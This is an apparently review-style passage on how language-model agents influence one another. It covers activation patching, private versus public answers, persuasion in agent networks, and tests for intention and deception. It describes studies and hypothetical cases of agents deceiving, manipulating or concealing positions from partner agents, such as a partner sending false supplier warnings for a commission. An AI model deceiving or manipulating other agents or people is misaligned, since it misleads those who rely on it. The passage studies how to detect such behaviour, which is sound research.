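The patches described so far change one decision, but in a long interaction each decision also affects what the other agent does next. Lorè and colleagues studied this in their third experiment on repeated games, using the Prisoner's Dilemma with Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3. They looked for a direction in the activations (a particular combination of activation values) that distinguished cooperative messages from selfish ones.

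For each tested layer, the researchers averaged the final-token activations for each of the two kinds of message and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They gave equal weight to cases where the partner had last chosen A and cases where it had chosen B, so that the direction didn't just reflect the partner's previous move. They first tested the direction by adding it to the activations in decisions they hadn't used to find it, and measuring the change in the log-odds of A. For comparison, they added a random direction of the same size.

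They then removed the direction before every choice in new games. If h is the activation vector and d is the direction, scaled to length 1, the changed vector is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

The agents still wrote their messages normally, but each changed choice became part of the history for the following rounds. The researchers paired every game with an unmodified one that had the same cover story and random seed.

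Removing the direction in late layers made the agents switch actions more often, so this part of the activations affected the course of the whole game. Messages had generally made the agents' choices steadier in the same study, so the result suggests that activations related to a message's content contribute to that steadiness. It doesn't show what any single message did, because the researchers removed the direction throughout the game. It's also important to compare the result with the effect of removing random directions, since many disturbances to a late layer could make choices more erratic.

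Patching a single step could miss such an effect. Suppose an intervention gives an agent a 5% chance of breaking cooperation in each round, and one break ends cooperation for good. A one-step test would show a change of 5 percentage points, but over ten rounds cooperation would break down in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of games. In other games, a one-step test could overstate the lasting effect, because the partner's next message might correct the mistake. Patching one decision measures something like a fixed-history effect inside the receiver, while this experiment regenerates the messages and decisions that follow.

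### How far to trust a patch

A patched run combines parts of two computations, and the model might never produce that combination by itself. Off-policy edits to written reasoning have a similar problem. Kumarappan and Mujoo found a clear example with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features and then rebuilds them. Passing the activations through it without changing any feature lowered the probability of the peers' wrong answer by 9.4 percentage points, so they measured the effects of their later changes from this baseline.

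In the experiments by Meng and colleagues, patching single layers of Gemma-3-4B worked best at layer 15 but reversed the message's effect at some other layers. The reversal may reflect a real opposing process or may result from the unusual mixture of activations from two runs. Matching the size of patches, as several of these studies do, makes them easier to compare but doesn't make the mixture natural.

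Overdetermination inside a single model causes another difficulty. Suppose the warning can affect the buyer's decision by two paths, either of which would be enough. Patching one path into the reference run would recover nearly the whole effect, while blocking it in the original run would change almost nothing. Batra and colleagues found something similar when they blocked only the tokens just before the decision from attending to the partners' messages, but left the final token able to. This removed 9% of the influence in Qwen and less than 1% in Gemma.

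*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied cues inside a prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and not messages between agents. It traced the cues' effect to individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. In three models, resetting eight heads to their values from a run without the cue undid 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed. Resetting random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the effect was spread over more heads, and the same mechanism played only a modest role in free-form answers.

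Gupta and colleagues also compared two training stages of the same model. Swapping the attention patterns in six middle layers moved the effect of a cue 61% to 73% of the way from one stage's level to the other's. But in one of the two model families, some random sets of six layers did equally well, so the experiment failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Those random sets included layer 17, which contained another important head. When the researchers excluded that layer, each of 20 new random sets moved the effect by less than 30%. The influence evidently passed through more than one place, which testing only the middle layers would not have revealed.

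The result also depends on the metric. Suppose the buyer chooses Y with probability 50% in the reference run, 99% in the original run and 95% in the patched run. Recovery is 45/49, or 92%, on the probability scale, but 2.94/4.60, or 64%, in log-odds. Both figures are correct, but reporting only one of them can mislead readers.

With more than two options, the measured effect also depends on which probabilities are compared. On 50 questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo reset the 100 features that peer pressure had changed most. The probability of the peers' wrong answer fell by 21.9 percentage points, but the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the rest went to the two other wrong answers. The patch largely removed support for the peers' choice without restoring the original decision.

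The method also requires access to the model's activations, and usually the ability to change them. Outside researchers can't get this access to a closed model through an ordinary interface, so the patching experiments here use open models, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters. A company whose buyer agent runs on a closed model could test an open one instead, but the layers and routes that carry a message's effect may differ. Even Qwen and Llama models of similar size gave different results when researchers blocked attention.

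Copying activations is harder when the buyer writes a long answer. Most of these experiments read the choice from the next token, but a real buyer may write several paragraphs before choosing, and once the text differs between two runs, their tokens no longer match. A researcher could patch the activations before the buyer starts to write, sample many complete answers, and count the orders from Y. This would measure the patch's effect on a realistic decision, but it would need repeated sampling, as a counterfactual reroll does.

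## Was the receiving agent persuaded, or did it only go along?

Suppose reruns have shown that the warning caused the buyer to order from Y. The buyer may now consider X less reliable. It may instead think the same of X as before but defer to its partner. Or it may have given the answer that the situation seemed to call for, for example because it took the question to mean "What have you two agreed?"

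The difference affects what the buyer does next. A buyer that now considers X unreliable will probably avoid it next month too, while one that deferred may go back to X once the partner has left. The buyer's written reasons are little help, since agents in debates could often give their new answer before writing any reasoning. Other tests could separate the first two explanations:

| Test | Changed assessment | Deference |
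|---|---|---|
| Ask the buyer privately which supplier is better | Y | X |
| Remove the partner and its messages, but keep the buyer's own notes | It still avoids X | It returns to X |
| Give it a related task, such as planning next month's orders | It treats X as a risk | It treats X as before |
| Examine its activations | Its reasons for X no longer favour X enough to decide | Its reasons for X are intact and could still decide |

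An answer given for the occasion would change with the wording of the question, so researchers should also ask in more than one way.

### Asking in private

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, in which people only say that they agree, from private acceptance. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* also looked for compliance in models' votes on which fruit to display. When their peers preferred the other fruit, four of the six models voted with them more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. Names on the ballots give the models no information about the fruit, so the increase suggests deference.

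In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents debate decisions such as whether to submit a manuscript. Before each public statement, the agent also gave an off-the-record answer that its partner never saw. The public and off-the-record positions normally differed in about 3% of turns. When the prompt gave one agent a reason to please the other, that agent's positions differed in about 40% of turns, ranging from 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers treat the off-the-record answers only as answers to a different audience, not as the models' true beliefs.

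*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) gave agents private objections to a policy and found that 64% to 94% of them did not oppose it in a group discussion. This is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because the objections came from the prompt, which also told the agents that they wanted to fit in, and neutral statements counted as conforming. Without the instruction to fit in and the hints that everyone else agreed, the figure was still 52% to 92%. But the experiment shows how models play characters with hidden objections, and they may treat their own answers differently.

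*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern, with agents giving a false answer more often in private than in public. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them, the attackers, kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer, in a separate call kept out of the discussion. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Without attackers, 0.6% of agents ended with the false answer.

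The researchers then returned to the final round and asked the same agents in different ways:

| Question | Agents giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| The original question, which mentioned the agent's knowledge and the discussion | 58.8% |
| What is your own answer? | 53.1% |
| The same, with the agent's earlier messages anonymised | 53.9% |
| What did the group conclude? | 61.5% |

Most agents were therefore not just summarising the discussion or staying consistent with their own messages. The wording mattered more for some models. Asking Gemma 4 for its own answer lowered its rate from 69.8% to 54.8%.

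The experiments probably got different results because their prompts differed. The first three gave an agent a position or a role, and usually a social reason to hide its view. Huang and colleagues asked a factual question and gave the agents no reason to please anyone. When they questioned an agent privately, they also included the last five rounds of discussion, so the agent could still see the attackers' messages even though the other agents couldn't see its reply.

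### Reading a premise that nobody states

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside agents that had given in to a majority. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia. The agent needs an intermediate fact (Spain) that nobody mentions to reach its answer (Madrid). The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and a moderator asks the agent to answer again.

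They read the premise because an earlier attempt to read the answer had failed. In that attempt, which used multiple-choice questions, a coordinator told agents which letter to report, regardless of their own answer. The agent's own letter did not rank first in the activations in any of 1,000 cases, so this method could not detect even a known difference between an agent's answer and what it reported.

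To read the premise, Ni and Zou took the activations at the last token before the second answer. One way to turn such activations into words is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer. They mainly used a refinement called the Jacobian lens, which first adjusts for how that layer usually affects the last one:

token scores = W · norm(J h)

Here h is the activation vector, J is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the last layer, norm rescales the result, and W turns it into a score for every token. The researchers measured how often the premise ranked among the top 100 tokens and subtracted how often an unrelated place did. They preregistered their tests by fixing the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data.

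They also ran a control with the agent's first answer hidden, in case the agent was just working backwards from "Madrid" to "Spain". The table shows how many agents gave in and, for those agents, by how many percentage points the original premise exceeded the unrelated place.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise | Gave in, first answer hidden | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 89% | 43 |
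| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 73% | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 36% | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 71% | 25 |

The premise was clearly readable in three of the four models when the first answer was visible. It was readable in all four when that answer was hidden, so the models could work out the premise again from the question.

The signal was often faint. Requiring the premise to rank among the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100 would lower the first premise column to 12 points for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the others. The logit lens found much less in the same layers (6 points at most), although in two of the models it ranked the premise about as high as the Jacobian lens did when no cut-off was applied.

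Agents that gave in also represented the premise behind the peers' answer, such as Italy, more strongly than agents that had only been shown a mention of that answer did. This doesn't show that they had adopted the peers' reasoning. In three of the models, no agent gave in on questions about capitals, and in the other categories the wrong answer usually fitted many premises. The activations may only reflect an association between places.

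### Is a readable premise one the agent still holds?

A persuaded agent could still represent the original premise. It might accept Rome because it now believes Rome is the capital of Spain, while still placing the Sagrada Familia in Spain. The supplier case is even less clear, because a buyer that first preferred X for its price will still represent X as cheaper after the warning has convinced it that reliability matters more. Finding that premise in its activations would not show that it disagrees with its own order.

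Failing to find the original premise is also inconclusive, because the premise can disappear without any persuasion. When a coordinator told agents, without any argument, to give a wrong answer whatever they believed, nearly all complied. The original premise then exceeded the unrelated place by 25 points in Qwen3.5-4B, but by 4 points or less in the other models. An agent that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer.

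Ni and Zou therefore tested whether the premise could still change the answer. In agents that had given in, they strengthened the premise by adding its direction to the activations in one layer. At the best strength, the original answer became the most likely in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they added the direction for an unrelated place. For Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The method had no effect in Gemma or Llama, even though the premise was about as readable in Gemma as in Qwen3.6-27B.

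Ni and Zou say the result for the Qwen models looks like public compliance without private acceptance. That is plausible for the smaller model, but the evidence for the larger one is thin. They chose the best strength after seeing the results, and the uncertainty ranges for the two places meet. Strengthening a premise also shows only that the premise could lead the agent back to its old answer, not that the agent was withholding that answer.

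The activation readings did not improve group decisions either. When copies of each model debated freely, the researchers counted votes both from the activations and from the stated answers. In the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, the stated votes were at least as accurate as the votes read from activations in all four models.

### Persuasion that agents rarely mention

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied persuasion among 18 to 42 agents on a simulated social network. One agent promoted a policy statement, such as a ban on new petrol cars by 2035, and in half of the runs a second agent opposed it. The other agents could post, comment, like and repost. The researchers did 4,400 runs of ten rounds each, combining 55 statements, five networks taken from Twitter, and four GPT and Gemini models.

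After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent how far it agreed with the statement, on a seven-point scale. They read the probability of each option and calculated

stance = Σₖ pₖ (k − 1)/6

where option 1 is "strongly disagree" and option 7 is "strongly agree". An agent evenly split between "neutral" and "somewhat agree" scores 0.67. The paper calls this a belief probe, but it is a question put to the agent, not a classifier trained on its activations.

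When there were two persuaders, agents' stances moved towards that of the persuader whose posts they had just seen. The table gives the change in stance, on a scale of 0 to 100, associated with one more exposure. A relay is a persuader's message that arrives through another agent.

| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, in favour | +0.55 | +0.42 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
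| Direct, against | −0.69 | −0.55 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Relayed, in favour | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Relayed, against | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.53 |

Each agent saw about 50 direct messages from each side, so the small per-message associations add up to between a fifth and a third of the scale. The association was usually much weaker for relayed messages, except for those against the statement in Gemini 2.5 Pro. With only one persuader, exposure predicted almost nothing.

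These are associations, because the agents' own follows and reposts partly determined what they saw. The direct results kept their signs when the researchers controlled for the agent, round, network, topic and previous stance, but the relay results were less stable. A smaller test gives better evidence that content mattered. When the researchers reversed the opening statement and kept the network and roles the same, the average direction of movement also reversed in three of the four combinations of model and set-up.

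The agents hardly ever mentioned these shifts. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal and 0.11% a hardening, though 12.4% expressed a softer position. Someone reading only the transcript would therefore miss most of the shifts, as they would have in the discussions Huang and colleagues studied. But the agents weren't necessarily hiding anything. Nobody in the network had asked them where they stood, and commenters on someone else's post don't usually mention how their own views have changed.

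### Does persuasion affect an unrelated task?

A changed view might also show up in later behaviour. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) first measured how long changes of stance last. They asked small models for a view on topics such as geoengineering, gave them a one-sentence argument for the other side, then asked again, and a third time after eight unrelated questions.

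| Model | Argument | Change persisted | Change faded | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | None | 51.5% | 28.6% | 19.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Evidence | 68.4% | 20.9% | 10.7% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | None | 32.7% | 5.6% | 61.7% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Evidence | 45.9% | 3.1% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 86.7% | 0.5% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Evidence | 80.6% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

A lasting change of stance is poor evidence of persuasion by itself, because it can happen even when no one has made an argument. In the rows without an argument, GPT-4.1 nano changed its stance and kept the new one in half of the trials. Adding an argument raised the share of lasting changes by 17 percentage points for GPT-4.1 nano and 13 for Mistral, but lowered it for Llama.

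In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 nano had a persuasive conversation, a neutral one with the same number of turns, or none. It then wrote code or researched an unrelated topic on the web.

| Average per task | No conversation | Neutral | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Web research, searches | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Web research, sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
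| Coding, seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |

The persuasive conversation increased research time by 56% and the number of sites by 16% compared with the neutral one. Compared with no conversation, it increased research time by only 15% and hardly changed the number of sites. In coding, the neutral conversation more than doubled the time, while the persuasive one left it close to the time with no conversation. Much of the apparent effect of persuasion therefore comes from using the neutral conversation as the baseline.

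The effect also didn't depend on whether the argument had changed the agent's stance. Agents that changed their stance spent 95 seconds on web research and made 3.2 searches, compared with 98 seconds and 3.0 searches for those that didn't. The combinations of persona and tactic that changed more stances did not reliably produce larger changes in behaviour either. The persuasive text may have affected the later task simply by being in the context.

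Jeong and colleagues also skipped the conversation and wrote a belief directly into the prompt. Agents told that they believed a claim made 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for agents told that they disbelieved it and 4.3 for agents told to stay neutral. The prompt also told the first two groups to act consistently with their belief or disbelief, so this partly tests whether agents follow instructions. The stated belief reduced searching, whereas the persuasive conversation increased it. If the conversation had worked by giving the agent a belief, it should probably have reduced searching too.

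### What "persuaded" can mean for a language model

None of these conversations changed the model's weights. If someone deletes the warning and everything written after it, the buyer goes back to choosing Y in 25% of runs, however convinced it seemed. Any influence that continues after the partner is gone has to come from text that the software keeps, such as the buyer's notes or a summary of the conversation. The eight unrelated questions don't test for this lasting influence, because the argument and the agent's replies stay in the context.

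It still makes sense to call the buyer persuaded if the warning changes its private answers, its choices in related tasks and the way it weighs the facts, and these changes agree. None of the three main studies shows this. Ni and Zou found agents that changed their answer while still computing the premise of the old one. In the network experiment, answers to the stance question changed while messages rarely mentioned it. Jeong and colleagues found that behaviour changed whether or not the stance had. So a researcher who has measured only one of these changes should name that change, for example by writing that the buyer "rated X lower when asked" rather than "was persuaded".

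The private answers that Huang and colleagues collected come closer to showing that the agent changed its assessment, since 86% of the false answers remained when the researchers asked for the agent's own view. A related task could test this further. In the supplier case, the researcher could give the buyer an urgent order and see whether it asks X for a delivery guarantee.

### When asking changes the agent

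Asking an agent for its view can change what it does next. In Ni and Zou's experiment, agents gave a first answer only because the researchers asked for one. Keeping that answer in the context made Qwen3.5-4B agents far less likely to give in to their peers, but made Llama agents more likely to. A researcher who asks the buyer for its preference before the warning arrives, and leaves the reply in the context, may therefore measure a very different effect than one who doesn't.

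After the argument, Jeong and colleagues asked the agent to state whether it agreed, restate the position in its own words and name a consideration it would apply in future. The neutral conversations included the same steps. These requests are part of the treatment, so the experiment can't separate their effect from the argument's.

In the network experiment, the software turned each agent's stance score into a sentence in its instructions, such as "You somewhat agree with the statement". A shift in one answer could therefore carry over into later rounds through those instructions.

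In the runs with one persuader, the labels also didn't match the scores. The software labelled any score below 0.3 as neutral, but an agent that answers "neutral" scores 0.5, which the software labelled "somewhat agree". An agent that repeats this new label scores 0.83, which becomes "strongly agree". If the software updated the labels every round, as the paper's description suggests, an agent could drift from neutral to strong agreement without reading any posts. This may help explain why exposure predicted so little in those runs. With two persuaders, the labels and scores matched.

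The safest approach is to ask a copy of the agent and discard the reply, as Huang and colleagues did, so that the original conversation continues as if nobody had asked. If a company can't copy its agent, it can ask in a random half of conversations and check whether later orders differ from those in the other half. Neither method shows that the agent had a view before it was asked, because a buyer that has never compared X and Y on reliability will still answer when asked which is more reliable.

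## Can these methods show that one agent manipulated another?

If a buying agent cannot see the delivery records, measurements of that agent alone cannot show whether a warning about late deliveries is true. Suppose two companies use the same buying agent, and at each company a partner writes that X missed two deliveries. The first company's records confirm this, but at the second company X has never been late. Neither buyer can see the records, so both read exactly the same text, and the warning raises Y's share of orders by 45 points at both companies. The buyers' activations are also the same, so patching them would give the same recovery ratio.

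Whether the second partner manipulated its buyer depends on other facts, such as what the partner was trying to achieve, what it knew about X, and what the buyer would have chosen if it had seen the records. Researchers can test some of these by rerunning the sender as well as the receiver, but they disagree about which facts matter.

### What counts as manipulation?

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions of manipulation and finds that they depend on four things: whether the sender has an incentive to influence the receiver, whether the sender intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it causes harm. The paper doesn't settle on one definition, because each of the four is disputed.

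An AI system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so increases the reward it gets in training. But a system may never act on that incentive, and an untrained system could produce manipulative text by chance. Intent is even harder to establish. One definition of manipulation requires the manipulator to influence someone intentionally and covertly, another requires only an aim and recklessness about the means, and a third leaves intent out. A definition that leaves out intent also covers accidents, but there is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system.

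Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it but don't accept it. Harm is less clearly necessary. Changing the default on organ-donor forms greatly increases registrations, mostly because people don't bother to change it, and many would call this manipulation beneficial.

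Other definitions focus on reasoning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about influence on people, says manipulation often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to avoid careful scrutiny. But Carroll and colleagues point out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking also work on emotions without clearly seeming manipulative.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of influence between AI agents by how each affects the receiver's decision. In persuasion, the sender provides information, arguments or framings that the receiver uses in its reasoning. In deception, the sender introduces false information. In coercion, the sender threatens and imposes penalties, and the receiver changes its behaviour to avoid them. The definitions don't rely on covertness or autonomy because it is unclear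 what it would mean for an AI agent to be aware of an influence attempt, or to have autonomy that someone could undermine.

These schemes can classify the same message differently. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and note that true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. Smith and colleagues list exploiting biases as a persuasion technique, and count only verifiably false statements when they score deception. A partner that truthfully reports X's two missed deliveries but leaves out that Y missed nine could therefore be a manipulator under the first scheme and a persuader under the second.

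Each condition calls for its own comparison:

| Condition | Comparison in the supplier case |
|---|---|
| The sender has an incentive | The partner's rewards or commission if the buyer orders from Y and if it orders from X |
| The sender aims at the decision | The partner's messages when the order is still open and when Y already has it |
| The sender doesn't believe its message | The partner's messages when its records show missed deliveries and when they show none |
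| The receiver is misled | The buyer's choice after the warning and after reading the full records |
| The message bypasses the receiver's reasoning | The buyer's response to strong and weak evidence in the same tone |
| The sender hides its aim | The buyer's choice when it knows about the partner's commission and when it doesn't |
| The receiver is harmed | The outcome of this order and of the order the buyer would otherwise have placed |

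### Did the sender aim at the decision?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking what would happen if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that other action been certain to bring about the same outcome. With U for how much the agent values the result, a for its action, a′ for the alternative and O for the outcome, the condition is

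E[U | a] ≤ E[U | a′, with O as it would have been under a]

Suppose the partner gains 10 points if the buyer orders from Y and loses 1 point by sending a warning, because someone might check it. The buyer orders from Y 70% of the time after the warning and 25% of the time after silence, so the warning is worth 0.70 × 10 − 1 = 6 points on average and silence is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. If the buyer ordered from Y 70% of the time even without the warning, silence would be worth 7 points and the partner would prefer it. The partner therefore sends the warning to get the order. Suppose the warning also leads the buyer to file a complaint against X, which doesn't matter to the partner. If the buyer filed the complaint either way, silence would still be worth 2.5 points and the partner would still send the warning, so the complaint is only a side effect.

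Some actions have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good as the action taken, and they count every outcome in that set as intended.

Nobody can directly measure a language model's values as numerical scores, so the researchers also give a version that uses only behaviour. An evaluator fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. The researchers prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice under every such change and switches actions only when it gains by switching. Language models meet these conditions approximately at best.

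In one demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the question already mentioned a banana, the model simply agreed that it was a great choice. When the question mentioned an apple instead, the model kept hinting. The apple version is a useful control because it shows that not every added fruit changes the model's behaviour. However, these are single conversations, and a proper test needs many reruns of each version.

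In the supplier case, a researcher could tell the partner that the buyer has already committed to Y, and rerun the partner 100 times. If the number of warnings falls from 90 to 15, the partner was probably warning to influence the order. As a control, the researcher could tell the partner that the buyer has already committed to an unrelated purchase, such as office chairs.

This test can't distinguish a selfish partner from a helpful one. A partner whose goal is to protect the buyer from late deliveries would also stop warning once the buyer had chosen Y. To separate them, the researcher has to change the partner's goal, for example by removing a commission on orders from Y. If the partner's records on X stay the same and it warns in 90% of runs with the commission but 20% without it, the commission accounts for most of the warnings. Removing the commission also shortens the prompt and makes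 the choice of supplier less prominent, so a better comparison might be an equal commission on orders from X.

A changed prompt can also mislead the researcher. In another demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to give the user this knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made the model recognise what the instructions were for, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Similarly, telling the partner that the buyer has committed to Y may only signal that there is nothing left to discuss.

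Changing the prompt would also miss manipulative habits learned in training. Carroll and colleagues note that a language model can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating internet text, or because the behaviour won approval from the people who rated its answers. A partner with such a habit might write alarming warnings whatever its current goal, and the test would not detect any intention behind them.

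### Did the sender believe its own warning?

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward and other colleagues defined deception, again using only behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the definition. A sender deceives a receiver about a proposition if

1. the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision,
2. the receiver believes the proposition, and it is false, and
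3. the sender doesn't believe it.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false.

Their example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and it chooses to defend or retreat. A second agent sees this move, but not the signaller's strength, and decides whether to attack. It wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

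The signaller's best policy is always to defend, and the second agent's is to attack only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating. It would get 3 by retreating if it were certain not to be attacked, so it defends to prevent an attack. The second agent acts as though the weak signaller were strong, which is false, and would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. The signaller defends whether it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural definition it doesn't believe that it is strong. The game therefore meets all three conditions.

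In the supplier case, researchers can test for the third condition by changing the partner's records. If the partner warns in 90% of runs when its records show two missed deliveries and 5% when they show none, its warnings depend on the evidence. If it warns in 90% of runs either way, it would have sent the warning whether or not the warning was true. This test separates a lie from an honest mistake, because a partner that had copied an error from its records would stop warning once the records were corrected. It doesn't separate lying from carelessness, though some definitions of manipulation would cover both.

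Asking the sender is less reliable. After each run, Smith and colleagues asked the sender whether it had said anything it believed to be false. The share of false claims that senders acknowledged ranged from 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A sender that doesn't acknowledge a false claim may have made it by mistake, or may be answering the question falsely.

The definition may also be too broad. Suppose an old price list leads the buyer to think that Y is cheaper than it is. The partner knows the real price but doesn't mention it, and sends a true warning about X to get the order for Y. The buyer would have chosen X if it had known the price. Under a literal reading of the definition, the partner has deceived the buyer about the price, although it never mentioned the price and didn't cause the mistake. Many people would blame the partner for staying silent, but few would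 call the warning itself deceptive.

### Does a manipulator need to understand its target?

A skilled human manipulator is thought to know what the target believes and wants. If effective persuasion required this knowledge, a large message effect would be some evidence that the sender had worked out how to influence this particular receiver. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now well behind current systems.

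In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose policy proposal A over B and C. The target knows only some of the facts and at first prefers C. With all the facts it would prefer B, but if it learns two particular facts and not the others, it will prefer A. The persuader must therefore reveal those two facts and withhold the others. In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" condition, it has to ask or guess.

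| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that follows fixed rules | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| A bot that follows fixed rules | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

The bot answered questions honestly but never volunteered anything, and only relevant facts could change its choice. In the hidden condition, o3 did no better than chance against it. The model revealed 5.3 facts per game and asked about the bot's knowledge or values 4.7 times, while human persuaders revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 times.

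Against people with assigned values, o3 asked only 0.4 such questions per game in the hidden condition, but it still succeeded about half the time. The same facts would have persuaded the bot in 2% of those games. So successful persuasion is poor evidence that the sender has worked out what the receiver knows or wants.

The results are weaker evidence that o3 couldn't do so. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that its failure with the bot could reflect trouble planning over several steps or dealing with such an uncooperative partner. Human targets may have volunteered information, so o3 may have needed to ask less. The researchers also excluded 182 of the 413 games with assigned values because the target's first choice didn't fit those values, and none of the targets was another AI agent.

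In the supplier case, a researcher could rerun the partner after telling it that the buyer can look up X's delivery records. If false warnings fall from 90% of runs to 30%, the partner was relying on the buyer's ignorance, which is strong evidence that it was exploiting a weakness. If the rate doesn't change, the partner could still be manipulative, since it may send the same misleading message to everyone.

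### Was the receiver misled, and did it matter?

Swapping true content for false content can show how well a receiver resists falsehoods. The two messages should have the same form. "X missed two deliveries" and "Y missed two deliveries" are equally long, specific and confident, but the records might support only the first. Keeping the message the same and changing the records the buyer can consult is even better, because then wording can't explain the result. If the warning moves the buyer by 45 points when it is true and by 10 when it is false, the buyer is probably checking the records. If it moves the buyer by 45 points in both cases, the buyer either isn't checking them or has no way to.

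This swap measures something about the buyer and can't show that a particular warning was deceptive. It also misses statements that are true but misleading, such as a warning that X missed two deliveries that doesn't mention they were two out of 600.

To detect those, the researcher can give the buyer the complete records of both suppliers and see what it chooses. Suppose the informed buyer chooses Y in 30% of runs. In that case, the warning, which raised the figure from 25% to 70%, moved the buyer far from its informed choice. If the informed buyer chooses Y in 75% of runs, the warning moved it closer, even if the warning was false. The researcher still has to decide what counts as complete information, and a long file may confuse the buyer.

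Moore and colleagues built this comparison into their game. Whenever the persuader succeeds, the target chooses a proposal it would not have chosen with all the facts. But success didn't always leave the target worse off than before, because in some games A was also better for the target than C. With assigned values, the human target's choice was worth more to them in 19% of games than the bot's choice would have been, and never worth less.

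Whether there was harm therefore depends on what the outcome is compared with. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition in which an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. By that standard, moving a target from C to a slightly better A is harmless, although the persuader kept the target from finding out about B. In the supplier case, the company bears the loss from a bad order, so the researcher has to measure harm by the company's interests, not just the buyer's instructions.

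To test whether a warning bypasses the buyer's reasoning, a researcher could vary the strength of the evidence and keep the tone the same. "X missed two of its last four deliveries" should matter much more than "X missed two of its last 400". If both raise orders from Y by 45 points, the buyer is responding to something other than the strength of the evidence. This would fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer more often after generic text than after a bare claim. But the buyer could also be bad at judging proportions, and a weakness in the buyer doesn't show that the partner intended to exploit it.

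To test whether a hidden aim mattered, the researcher can tell the buyer about the partner's commission before the buyer reads the warning. If the effect falls from 45 points to 15, it depended largely on the buyer not knowing about the commission. But a sensible buyer might also discount a true warning from a paid partner, so the fall doesn't show that the warning was misleading. Asking the buyer whether it noticed any influence would be less reliable. Carroll and colleagues warn that even people tend to say yes when asked whether a system has changed their behaviour.

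### Persuasion, deception and coercion in negotiations

Smith and colleagues applied their three definitions to conversations between recent language models. They found that every model they tested could raise the approval rate of agents that review proposals. Their scheduling negotiations, however, are closer to the supplier case.

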